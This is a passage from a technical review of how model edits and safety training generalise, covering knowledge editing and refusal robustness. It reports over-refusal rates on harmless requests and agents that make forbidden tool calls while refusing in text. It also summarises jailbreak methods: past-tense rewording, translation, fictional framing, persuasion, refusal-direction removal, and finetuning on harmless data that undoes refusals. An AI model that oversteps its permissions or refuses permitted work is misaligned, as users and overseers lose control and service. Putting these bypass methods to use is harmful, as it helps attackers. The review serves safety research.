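Y(A, B) is the stored evidence that B supports A. The attention weight αᵢⱼ determines how much of that evidence reaches the hidden position. In models that represent positions by the distance between tokens, as most current ones do, position affects only the attention weight. Both arrangements use the same stored evidence, so training on one also strengthens that evidence for the other.

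Jeon and colleagues proved that the inner product of the two gradients is always positive for the stored weights that involve B. A small step on these weights in the trained arrangement therefore makes the reversed answer more probable, by the first-order rule. A left-to-right model trained on "A is B" is never trained to produce A from B, so it strengthens a different entry, Y(B, A).

The stored evidence helps only if the model also attends to B in the new arrangement. For RoPE, the most common way of encoding distance, the researchers proved that attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, but the proof relies on an idealized statistical assumption about the model's vectors. ALiBi, a simpler method, only adds a term for distance to each score, so the correlation is perfect. With absolute positions, the stored evidence itself depends on where B appears.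 This explains why the position encoding affected their small models' reverse scores so much.

This account is consistent with the evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues that models store the two directions of a fact separately, since it also has separate entries for getting from A to B and from B to A. The two arrangements share the entry for getting from B to A. That also fits the finding that reversal fails completely if training never hides the name.

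Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not explain how a model learns that "parent" and "child" are inverses, or when a model will wrongly reverse a statement.

### From one layer to large models

The gradient rule holds for a model of any depth, but the theorems about reversal and two-hop questions apply only to models with at most one layer. Experiments on deeper models match several of the theorems' predictions. For example, when Jeon and colleagues finetuned the much larger diffusion model LLaDA on facts in one order, the reversed answers gradually became more probable, though never as probable as the trained ones. This supports the theory but doesn't prove that the same mechanism is at work, because a deeper model could show the same pattern for other reasons.

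The first-order rule is most reliable for short training, such as a typical edit. Over thousands of steps, the terms it leaves out can add up, and the gradients change. Ren's thesis assumes only that the ranking of which examples affect each other most stays roughly stable, which held for most of the training in its digit experiments. The simple rule also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers often use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the change to each weight, so some weights count more than others in the inner product.

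A calculation at the start of training can miss overlap that training later creates, as identity examples show. At first, the model's internal vectors for Alice and Bob have almost no overlap. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and the identity example "The name of Bob is Bob" teaches the model to produce Bob from either name, which makes the two vectors more alike. After that, training it to produce Alice from Alice also raises Alice's score when the input is Bob, as the reversal requires.

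Large models have many more chances to develop such overlap, because they represent millions of things with shared features instead of giving each its own coordinate. Medical text uses "Advil" and "ibuprofen" in similar ways, so their internal vectors are probably similar, and a patch that mentions one should partly carry over to the other.

Training can also produce overlap that follows logical relations. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 27 transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Half the families had all their relations in the training data, while the other half lacked the facts about who was whose father or mother. Every model learned its training data perfectly. The models trained with weak weight decay all did poorly on the missing facts. When weight decay was stronger, some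 models still failed, but others got nearly all the missing facts right.

The researchers then compared a model that had succeeded with one that had failed. In the middle layers of the successful model, each relation r behaved like a matrix Mᵣ, with sᵀMᵣo high when o was the r of s. Transposing the "husband" matrix gave a working "wife" matrix, and multiplying "husband" by "mother" gave "father". When the researchers edited a fact in a model with this structure, its reverse and other dependent facts also changed. In models without this structure, the edit succeeded but the dependent facts did not change.

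These models had 206 million parameters and had seen little except family relations, and whether the structure appeared depended partly on their random starting weights. Kim and colleagues therefore show that carry-over is possible in an ordinary left-to-right transformer, but not that commercial models have the structure it needs. Their results are also a reason for developers not to rely on training scores, since the models that generalized and those that didn't both had perfect scores.

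Overlap is common in existing models but often unhelpful. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) tracked facts connected to an updated one by up to five links. Even five links away, the update made models give wrong answers to some questions they had previously answered correctly, and this damage was more persistent in larger models. An update can therefore be local, in that its logical consequences do not follow, and still change distant facts that should have stayed the same.

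## What model internals show after a patch

A patched model's answers don't show why it failed on a particular case. Researchers therefore also study its weights and its *activations*, the vectors it computes while processing a text. They do this in three ways:

- **Correlation** compares an internal measurement with the model's behavior. It can help predict which answers will change, but it doesn't show the cause.
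- **Probing** tests whether a simple classifier can read some piece of information out of the activations. The model itself may never use that information.
- **Intervention** changes an activation or a weight and observes the output. It can show that a component matters, but not that the component stores the fact or that the model has no other route to the answer.

### Which facts change together

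By the gradient rule, a small training step on one question affects another to the extent that their gradients point the same way. Qin and colleagues tested whether this predicts what happens after an edit. For two facts x and y, each written as a question q with an answer a, they computed

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

GradSim is the cosine between the two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, then measured how much more probable the right answers to RippleEdits questions became. The correlation between this increase and GradSim was as high as 0.85. But the results formed two clusters, probably of successful and failed edits, and a gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one.

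Two statements can have similar gradients even when they contradict each other. After an edit to make the models say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the statement and its negation were very similar, and their probabilities rose almost together. Conversely, in Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, the same fact had nearly unrelated gradients in the two languages, and edits made in one language carried over poorly to the other.

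Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, predict the spread of an edit without computing gradients. Their method, CLaRE, computes the cosine between two facts' activations, taken from one middle layer at the end of the subject's name. They tested it on three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with five editing methods and 1,000 pairs of facts per model. Each pair had an edited fact and one that should have stayed the same. The rank correlation between the cosine and the size of the change in the second fact was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

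The exact correlations are uncertain. For Llama 3, they are 0.80 to 0.88 in the paper's main results but 0.62 to 0.71 in its layer-by-layer comparison. The researchers also chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation.

GradSim is mainly evidence about carry-over and CLaRE about over-reach, so CLaRE's higher scores don't make it a better predictor of carry-over. Qin and colleagues, who studied GradSim, measured whether right answers became more probable. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, who studied CLaRE, measured any change in facts that should have stayed the same. For facts of that kind, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation with GradSim.

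CLaRE could help a developer choose which facts to check after a patch, since the facts at risk are often hard to guess. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection. In one cluster of 1,149 closely linked facts, 87.9% of the links connected facts about different subjects.

### Old facts that survive an edit

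Edited models sometimes revert to the old fact. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that had been edited to name Donald Trump as president but named Joe Biden again when the prompt began "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" When the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, Llama-3-8B gave that answer in 72.5% of cases after editing with AlphaEdit and 55.0% after editing with ROME. These rates probably overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers selected test cases that fit their definition of it.

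To find out why adding text to the question brought back the old answer, researchers ran the edited model on the plain question and replaced its activation at the last token with the one from the longer prompt. In later layers, this made the old answer more probable than the new one. They traced the effect partly to specific attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. However, all the added texts mentioned the old answer, so the model may have copied it from the prompt instead of recalling it.

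Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, offer stronger evidence, because their prompts did not mention the old answer. They edited three models with ROME and MEMIT, then used 3,000 edits to find a single set of weights in an edited layer that many different edits depend on. They tested this set on other edits involving the same ten relations. With the weights active, the original answer was more probable than the new one for at most 7.2% of these edits. Switching off the weights, between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer, raised this to between 68% and 82%. They chose the weights without using any information about these particular facts, so the original answers must still have been encoded in the model.

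Most edits also seem to need these weights to work. When the researchers kept them switched off during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Measurements inside the models suggest that an edit adds a strong signal, which later attention layers then weigh too heavily. The later feed-forward layers work much as they did before. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it, and that this is why related facts don't change.

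This explanation fits the Harry Potter edit, after which most chains of questions still led to Hogwarts, but the experiments behind it covered only the edited facts. It's not very surprising that the old facts survived, since ROME changes one layer and most facts depend on several. These results don't show whether ordinary finetuning also leaves old answers intact. A developer can test for that by mentioning the old answer in the prompt, as in "I've always taken ibuprofen with my warfarin, and that's fine, isn't it?"

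### Forward and reverse facts

Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately, even after training that overcomes the reversal curse. They compared feed-forward activations in their models trained with hidden words, just before the model answers. Averaged over 20 facts, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Some distance is expected, because the model is about to produce a different name in each case.

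The activations for a fact and its reverse could be far apart and still be linked, if the same shift always led from one to the other. To look for such a shift, the researchers subtracted the reverse's activation from the fact's, then trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. In the left-to-right models, the probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In the BERT-style models, it mainly confused such pairs with two facts about the same subject.

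This is evidence against a simple link, but there could still be a more complicated one that a linear probe would miss. It also doesn't show that every model must store the directions separately, since some of Kim and colleagues' small models linked them. A developer can't tell from correct reversed answers alone whether a model links the directions or stores them separately. The difference matters for later patches, because changing one of two separate entries may not change the other.

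### Layer order in two-step questions

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether edited models fail on two-step questions because the edit puts the new fact in the wrong layer, too late for the first step or too early for the second. One example question is which country the world's tallest building is in. If an edit to the first step makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the correct answer becomes France. If an edit to the second step moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the correct answer becomes Spain.

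They used ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers and tested it on 240 questions where the edit applied to the first step and 359 where it applied to the second. The last column comes from a separate test of 100 edits and shows how often the model still preferred the correct answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Layers edited | First step edited | Second step edited | Average | Similar subjects unaffected |
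|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

As the layer account predicts, edits to the first step worked better in an early layer, and edits to the second step worked better in a late one. Late edits carried over less well to rewordings of the edited fact, which partly hid this pattern. As a share of accuracy on those rewordings, success with an edited second step rose from about 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20.

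A developer usually can't know in advance whether a question will need the edited fact first or second, so the researchers inserted the same fact into six layers. This nearly doubled the average score, but the whole gain came from questions whose second step was edited, where the right answer is the same as the edited answer. A model that outputs "Spain" too readily would do well on these questions. The low score on similar subjects suggests that the edited model does this, which probably accounts for at least part of the gain.

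Results for the first step are consistent with this. With six layers edited, the model gave 23 right answers, but it would have given 52 if the researchers had ruled out the edited answer, such as "Eiffel Tower". So the model was sometimes repeating the edited answer instead of giving the conclusion that should follow from it. In 46% of cases, the old answer was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens.

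Layer order therefore explains some failures but not all of them, since Balesni and colleagues' models still failed when the order was right.

### How safety training changes a model

Unlike these edits, safety training uses many examples and aims to change the response to a whole class of requests. In an early study of its internal effects, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language in which a request combines a task with an object. Neither part alone determines whether the request is safe, as with "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb". The researchers also compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions.

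For each request, they measured whether its activation a was closer to the average for unsafe requests, μᵤ, or for safe ones, μₛ:

τ = ‖a − μᵤ‖ − ‖a − μₛ‖

A positive τ means the request is closer to the safe average. After safety training, safe and unsafe requests formed two clusters, especially in deeper layers. In the artificial setting, the change to the weights, ΔW, also had a strong effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones.

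They then added αΔW to the weights from before safety training. Increasing α moved the clusters further apart, and values above 1 could make refusals more robust than the original training had. This intervention is better evidence than the clusters alone that the weight change causes the separation. The comparison of Llama base and chat models is weaker evidence, because they differ in more than safety training.

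The study also suggests how a safety patch can miss a case it logically covers. Unsafe requests that got past the training had activations close to those of safe requests, so the weight change had little effect on them.

Later studies complicate this account. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety-specific directions in the weights or activations of five Llama and Qwen models and found none. The main directions in which safety training changed the weights made later training more effective, whether its content was useful or harmful. This is compatible with the finding that the weight change acts mainly on unsafe requests, but it suggests that a developer can't protect safety just by keeping later updates away from those directions. They also found that harmful and helpful prompts had overlapping activations, which is harder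 to reconcile with two clusters.

The location of the change is also unclear. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that safety training, unlike the other kinds of finetuning it examined, mostly disrupted features in earlier layers. A change in an early layer could still produce clusters that become clear only in later layers.

A patch can undo safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. A developer should therefore repeat the refusal tests after any patch, including a patch about painkillers.

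The researchers converted the activation after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. After harmless finetuning of a version of Llama with extra safety training, the scores for tokens that begin a refusal still rose through the layers, but the scores for tokens that begin a compliant answer rose more. This suggests that the finetuning overrode the refusal without erasing it, though this method can't show what caused the change.

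Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the safe model into the finetuned one. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. That activation already contains the results of all earlier layers and almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage had occurred. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the final layer's computation is the main cause. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of harmful answers back to zero, which is better evidence that the underlying ability survived.

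### Do the findings about facts apply to refusals?

Refusals and facts both show signs that training can suppress an earlier behavior without removing it. But there is reason to expect refusals to carry over to new cases more easily than facts, because many requests may share one refusal mechanism. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that removing a single direction from a model's activations suppresses refusals of harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Later work complicates this with evidence of several such directions, and of separate mechanisms for recognizing harm and for refusing, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

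Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, identified connections between neurons that were active during refusals in both English and another language. When they replaced the activity of these neurons with its average on harmless requests, the rate of harmful answers in languages other than English rose from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Doing the same to equally many random connections changed almost nothing, so the experiment is good evidence that refusals in different languages depend partly on the same components.

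Sharing some components doesn't guarantee that refusal training reaches every language, however. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones, in English and in four African languages. They then calculated how much of the English difference, r_en, reappeared in each language's own difference, r_ℓ:

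retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

In the reported middle layer, the share was below 10% for Twi, Hausa and Amharic in all the models listed, and sometimes negative. For Swahili, it reached about 27% in Llama but not in the other models. Harmful prompts adapted to the local culture had almost the same internal difference as literal translations, so cultural references were probably not the main obstacle.

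But these percentages describe activations, not how often the models refuse. The difference between harmful and safe prompts may also reflect recognition of harm more than the decision to refuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that similar internal directions in two languages do not reliably lead to similar behavior.

Findings about edited facts therefore may not apply to refusals, and vice versa. The warfarin patch is probably closer to an edited fact, because the right answer depends on what the model has learned about two particular drugs. A question about a headache doesn't look like a harmful request, so it may never activate the mechanism behind refusals.

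## Tests of refusal training on reworded and translated requests

Developers train models on a limited set of examples to refuse harmful requests, so they rely on the models also refusing requests in wordings and languages missing from the training data. Researchers test this by changing the wording, tense or language of requests that a model refuses and counting how often it then gives a harmful answer.

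### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, compared 100 direct harmful requests with questions about the same things in the past. They tried up to 20 past-tense wordings of each request and counted the request as a failure if any wording led to a harmful answer. They also ran the test in the future tense. The table shows the share of requests that failed for some of the models they tested, as judged by GPT-4.

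| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Twenty attempts make a failure more likely even if the wording has no effect, because a model's refusals vary by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling settings, and the model's decision changed at least once on 32% of them. But chance explains little of the result for GPT-4o, which gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests on the first past-tense attempt. The choice of judge matters more. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's failure rate over 20 attempts drops from 88% to 65%, and automatic judges also make errors.

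When a reworded request succeeded against the reasoning model o1-preview, the model often acknowledged in its reasoning summary that the request might be harmful, then treated it as a question about history and answered, though often with less specific information. This looks like an inductive gap, in which the model has learned a rule with an exception the developer didn't intend. Most models refused more reliably on topics such as harassment and disinformation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that those requests contain more telltale words. If so, the learned rule depends partly on vocabulary.

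"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" found that models often answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse when the requests are reworded in the past tense. In earlier studies, by contrast, refusals learned in English carried over to other languages, and the paper notes that refusals also carry over to some ways of encoding text. Its explanation is that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. The paper didn't measure this, and the explanation seems incomplete, since a model also has to tell languages apart to reply in the right one. A simpler possibility, which the paper also mentions, is that models may treat questions about the past as more benign than questions about the future.

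### Training on the missing tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to see whether training could close the gap. They used 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They mixed these with different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the model on the other 50 requests. They also measured how often it refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

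| Refusals as a share of the finetuning data | Harmful answers, past tense | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix worked on requests that were not in the training data, so it carried over from some harmful topics to others. This doesn't show that it would carry over to a new form of wording, because the training data included requests in the past tense. The researchers didn't report how the finetuned models handled requests in the future tense, which would have been a better test.

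Refusals of harmless requests rose quickly. Even so, the mildest version did better on both measures than the unmodified Llama-3 8B, which gave harmful answers to 27% of the past-tense requests and refused 19% of the harmless ones. Some of the false refusals may come from the uniform refusals used in training. Training a model to give the same sentence after every request on a sensitive topic provides no information about what made the request harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines training on the reasons for refusing, without the apology or the refusal itself, as a way to reduce false refusals.

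### The same test on later models

The gap between tenses persisted in models from late 2025. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 60 harmful requests about topics such as fraud, exam cheating and locally made weapons in West Africa. In English, the share of safe answers fell from 61.7% in the present tense to 16.7% in the past tense for GPT-5.1, from 40.0% to 15.0% for Claude and from 26.7% to 8.3% for Gemini.

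These figures don't show that the newer models were less safe than GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used requests that most models almost always refused when asked directly, whereas Said and Sani's models failed to refuse most of theirs even in the present tense. Some of the topics are also less clearly harmful. A teacher could reasonably ask how students used to cheat in exams, so a model that answers may be following a sensible rule.

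The future tense raised the share of safe answers from 40.0% to 57.2%, averaged over the three models and two languages, whereas the 2024 study found more harmful answers to future-tense requests than to direct ones. The 2024 study's repeated attempts may account for some of this difference. In both studies, though, the past tense was the weak point for every model tested.

Said and Sani also had native speakers write the requests in Hausa, a major West African language with relatively little training text. GPT-5.1 answered only 30.0% of the present-tense Hausa requests safely, about half its English rate. Claude and Gemini did somewhat better in Hausa than in English. In the past tense, GPT-5.1 did about equally badly in both languages, so a developer who measured the effect of language in only one tense would misjudge it in the other.

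### Translation into 60 languages

Larger studies of translation also cast doubt on whether refusals carry over easily between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 European languages and concludes that safety training in English does not transfer reliably, especially in smaller models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) covers 60 languages and uses two sets of harmful requests. The 200 from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, are short and direct. The 500 from WildGuard, a collection for training safety systems, are often framed misleadingly. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer from six of the models.

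| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Olmo refused every direct request in English but answered about one in seven after translation, so its English score said almost nothing about its safety in other languages. Llama did worst in English. Qwen and GPT-OSS were close to perfect everywhere, but GPT-OSS also refused 31.8% of harmless requests with nearly the same wording as the HarmBench ones and 45.1% of those based on WildGuard. (These two rates may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.)

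The uneven results fit some evidence from models' internal activations. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, removing the refusal direction found in English or Belarusian nearly eliminated refusals in all the languages tested. Removing the directions found in Bashkir and Tajik, where safety training had worked poorly, had no measurable effect in any language.

### When paraphrases matter

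Neuwinger and colleagues also wrote two paraphrases of each translated request. On WildGuard, the paraphrases got harmful answers more often than the main wording in all seven models they compared, by up to 3.7 percentage points. They found no such pattern on HarmBench.

They attribute this to the kind of request. A HarmBench request states directly what the user wants, and a paraphrase mostly restates it. In a WildGuard request, much of the text is there to make the request look acceptable, and a paraphrase changes that text. On this account, refusals carry over fairly well when the harmful content is stated openly, but less well when the model has to recognize it despite the framing.

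Another possible explanation is that some of the models may have learned to refuse the English originals, since the WildGuard requests come from the training portion of a public dataset. If so, the main translations might benefit more than the paraphrases, which are further from the text the models saw. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

The details of a request also mattered. Neuwinger and colleagues tried each wording with several sets of details, such as different substances or targets. Wordings that failed with only some of these sets accounted for at least 60% of all harmful answers, and testing a single set would have missed about half of the wordings that could fail. When the details came from the local culture, most models gave fewer harmful answers overall, though not always to the same requests. A developer who tests ten paraphrases of one request therefore learns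 little about how the model will respond if the request names a different substance.

Rewording a harmless request can also change whether a model refuses it. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, found models that accepted a harmless prompt but refused another with the same meaning. Two models with the same average rate of false refusals may still differ greatly in how consistently they treat similar prompts.

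### What else changes with the wording

Rewording or translating a request can change how hard it is to understand, how plausible an innocent purpose is, and how much harm an answer could do. The studies of tense and translation attribute the change in behavior to the change in form, but their comparisons cannot separate the effect of form from the effects of these other differences.

Putting a request in the past tense is the clearest example of a rewording that also changes the question. It turns a request for instructions into a question about what people did, which many encyclopedias answer. Whether refusing the direct request entails refusing the past-tense version depends on the intended rule. If the rule forbids giving usable instructions for causing harm, an answer that contains them breaks it, whatever the tense of the question. If the rule forbids helping people who seem to be planning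 harm, the past tense is weak evidence that the user isn't planning any.

Rewording a request sometimes changes the right answer. A user who asks whether to take ibuprofen with warfarin needs a warning not to, but a user who took both last week needs to know the signs of bleeding. An assistant that only repeated the patched warning would serve the second user badly.

Results on translated requests are hard to interpret because a model with a poor grasp of a language may give a useless answer that a judge counts as safe. Llama's fall from 13.0% to 5.3% after translation could therefore reflect better refusals or worse answers. Neuwinger and colleagues also replaced some details when translating the requests, and they acknowledge that a local name can make a request more harmful than the English original. Their paraphrases avoid part of this problem because both versions are in the same language.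 Their harmless requests also help because a model that refuses both the harmful and harmless versions is probably reacting to the form of the request.

All these tests also use ordinary chat, and *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that just giving a model access to a tool can change how it refuses.

### Fixes that cover many languages

Neuwinger and colleagues finetuned several smaller models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, then trained them further to prefer their own better answers. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers to the translated HarmBench requests fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. Olmo-3-7B's harmful answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

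Refusal improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included. This is carry-over in the strict sense, and stronger evidence of it than the past-tense fix, which added past-tense examples to the training data. But the training also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 84.0% to 68.5%, possibly because of the general instruction data that the researchers mixed in.

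### Fixes from one example of an attack

In this literature, an attack is a way of presenting a harmful request so that a model answers it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied what a developer can do after seeing one example of each of six attack strategies. They tested each fix on new harmful requests that used the same strategies, and on variants of the strategies that were not used to develop the fix.

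All five methods start by having a language model write many attacks similar to those already seen, with up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The most effective method used these attacks, along with harmless queries, to finetune a separate filter that checks the user's input before the main model receives it. Averaged over three main models, the filter cut the success rate of the seen strategies by 99.6% and of the unseen variants by 93.6%. A method that searches for text patterns also did well on the seen strategies but lost much more of its effect on the variants.

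When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, 12% of attacks across both test sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated examples. Variety also helped more than repetition in the synthetic documents of Slocum and colleagues.

This is the most encouraging result for narrow fixes, but it applies to a filter whose only task is to sort inputs. The main model's weights never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would learn as much from one example. The variants also modified known strategies, and an attacker who knows how the filter works may find a less similar one. The increase in refused harmless queries was small, but it would probably be larger in practice, because the filter trained on queries from the same collection the researchers used to measure refusals.

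### One attack type or several

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RASA, a method for training these models to refuse disguised requests. Many of their layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. RASA selects experts that are more active when an attack succeeds than when the model refuses the same request stated plainly. It trains only those experts to refuse, then trains the router to route the disguised request more like the plain one.

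The tests used three types of attack, which rely on altered text, fictional framing and persuasion. The table shows how often Qwen3-30B gave a harmless response to each type after training on one type or all three.

| Trained on | Altered text | Fictional framing | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Altered text | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Fictional framing | 2% | 100% | 19% |
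| Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each fix worked perfectly on its own type of attack and, with one exception, did little against the others. OLMoE, a smaller model, showed the same pattern, also with one large exception. In six of the twelve combinations of model, training and untrained attack, the model did slightly worse than before, although Liang and colleagues describe consistent improvements on unseen attacks. OLMoE showed more transfer on a second collection of harmful requests.

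Mixed training succeeded on all three types of attack, but it had also trained on all three, so this result reflects the coverage of its training. The mixed version of OLMoE still gave harmless responses to 87% to 99% of attacks on the second collection, which shows that the training carried over to new requests but doesn't show whether it carries over to new types of attack. Harmful conversations that stretch over several turns are a better test of new types. After RASA, OLMoE gave harmless responses to 68% of these and Qwen to 76%. Mixed training also raised Qwen's refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 24%.

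Another experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests how a safety fix can look broader than it is. They finetuned all of OLMoE's weights, which made 99% to 100% of its responses harmless. When they then forced the model to send each prompt to the experts it would have used before training, the rate fell to 54% to 61%. Much of the apparent repair had come from sending attacks to experts that were already safe, while the others remained only partly repaired. After RASA, the rate stayed at 94% or above under the same intervention.

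### Prefix patches

Arif and colleagues applied their prefix to three models that they had first made overly compliant. They trained it on one collection of harmful requests and tested it on 320 from HarmBench. The share of harmful answers fell from between 68% and 70% to zero in all three models, matching the safer models that served as teachers. With a plain instruction to be safe instead of the prefix, the share was between 28.1% and 57.4%.

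A score of zero on new requests doesn't by itself show that the patch carried over well, because a model that refused everything would also score zero, and Arif and colleagues don't report how often the patched models refuse harmless requests. One reason to suspect that they refuse everything is that, for each of the three models, the patched version and its teacher have the same perplexity, a measure of how predictable their text is, to four decimal places. That could be an error in the table, or both could be giving the same standard refusal to every request.

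Their prefix against toxic language is better evidence, since it had to make the model continue a text acceptably instead of refusing. With the prefix, the share of prompts that led Llama-2-7B to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 99.2% to 12.5%. On a second dataset not used in training, the share fell from 84.2% to 5.8%.

The toxicity prefix made gender bias slightly worse, so the researchers tried to combine it with a second patch. Averaging the two prefixes brought toxic continuations back for every prompt. Training the toxicity prefix further on gender bias nearly eliminated gendered language, but the share of prompts with toxic continuations rose from 43% to 58%, even when half as many toxicity examples again went into the second round.

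## Experiments on safety training in new situations

In the tests of tense and translation, a model could do harm only by writing something. An agent can also send money, change a record or ship a drug. The assistant in the running example might advise every patient on warfarin not to take ibuprofen and still fill their pharmacy orders for it.

### From chat to tools

For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 384 sets of matching harmful requests. Each set had a plain chat version and versions in which the model could use tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program marked tool calls as unsafe if, for example, they left out a required approval. The table shows how often five open models refused in chat, and how many of those refused requests led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

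| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on a refused request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is less reassuring because the model called a tool for only 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Part of the gap between chat and tool use may come from wording, since the tool versions of the requests named specific tools and the chat versions didn't.

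A model can even refuse and act in the same conversation. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final text, even when the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorized. The scoring was strict, though, because in most of the test domains any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, whatever the model did with the data.

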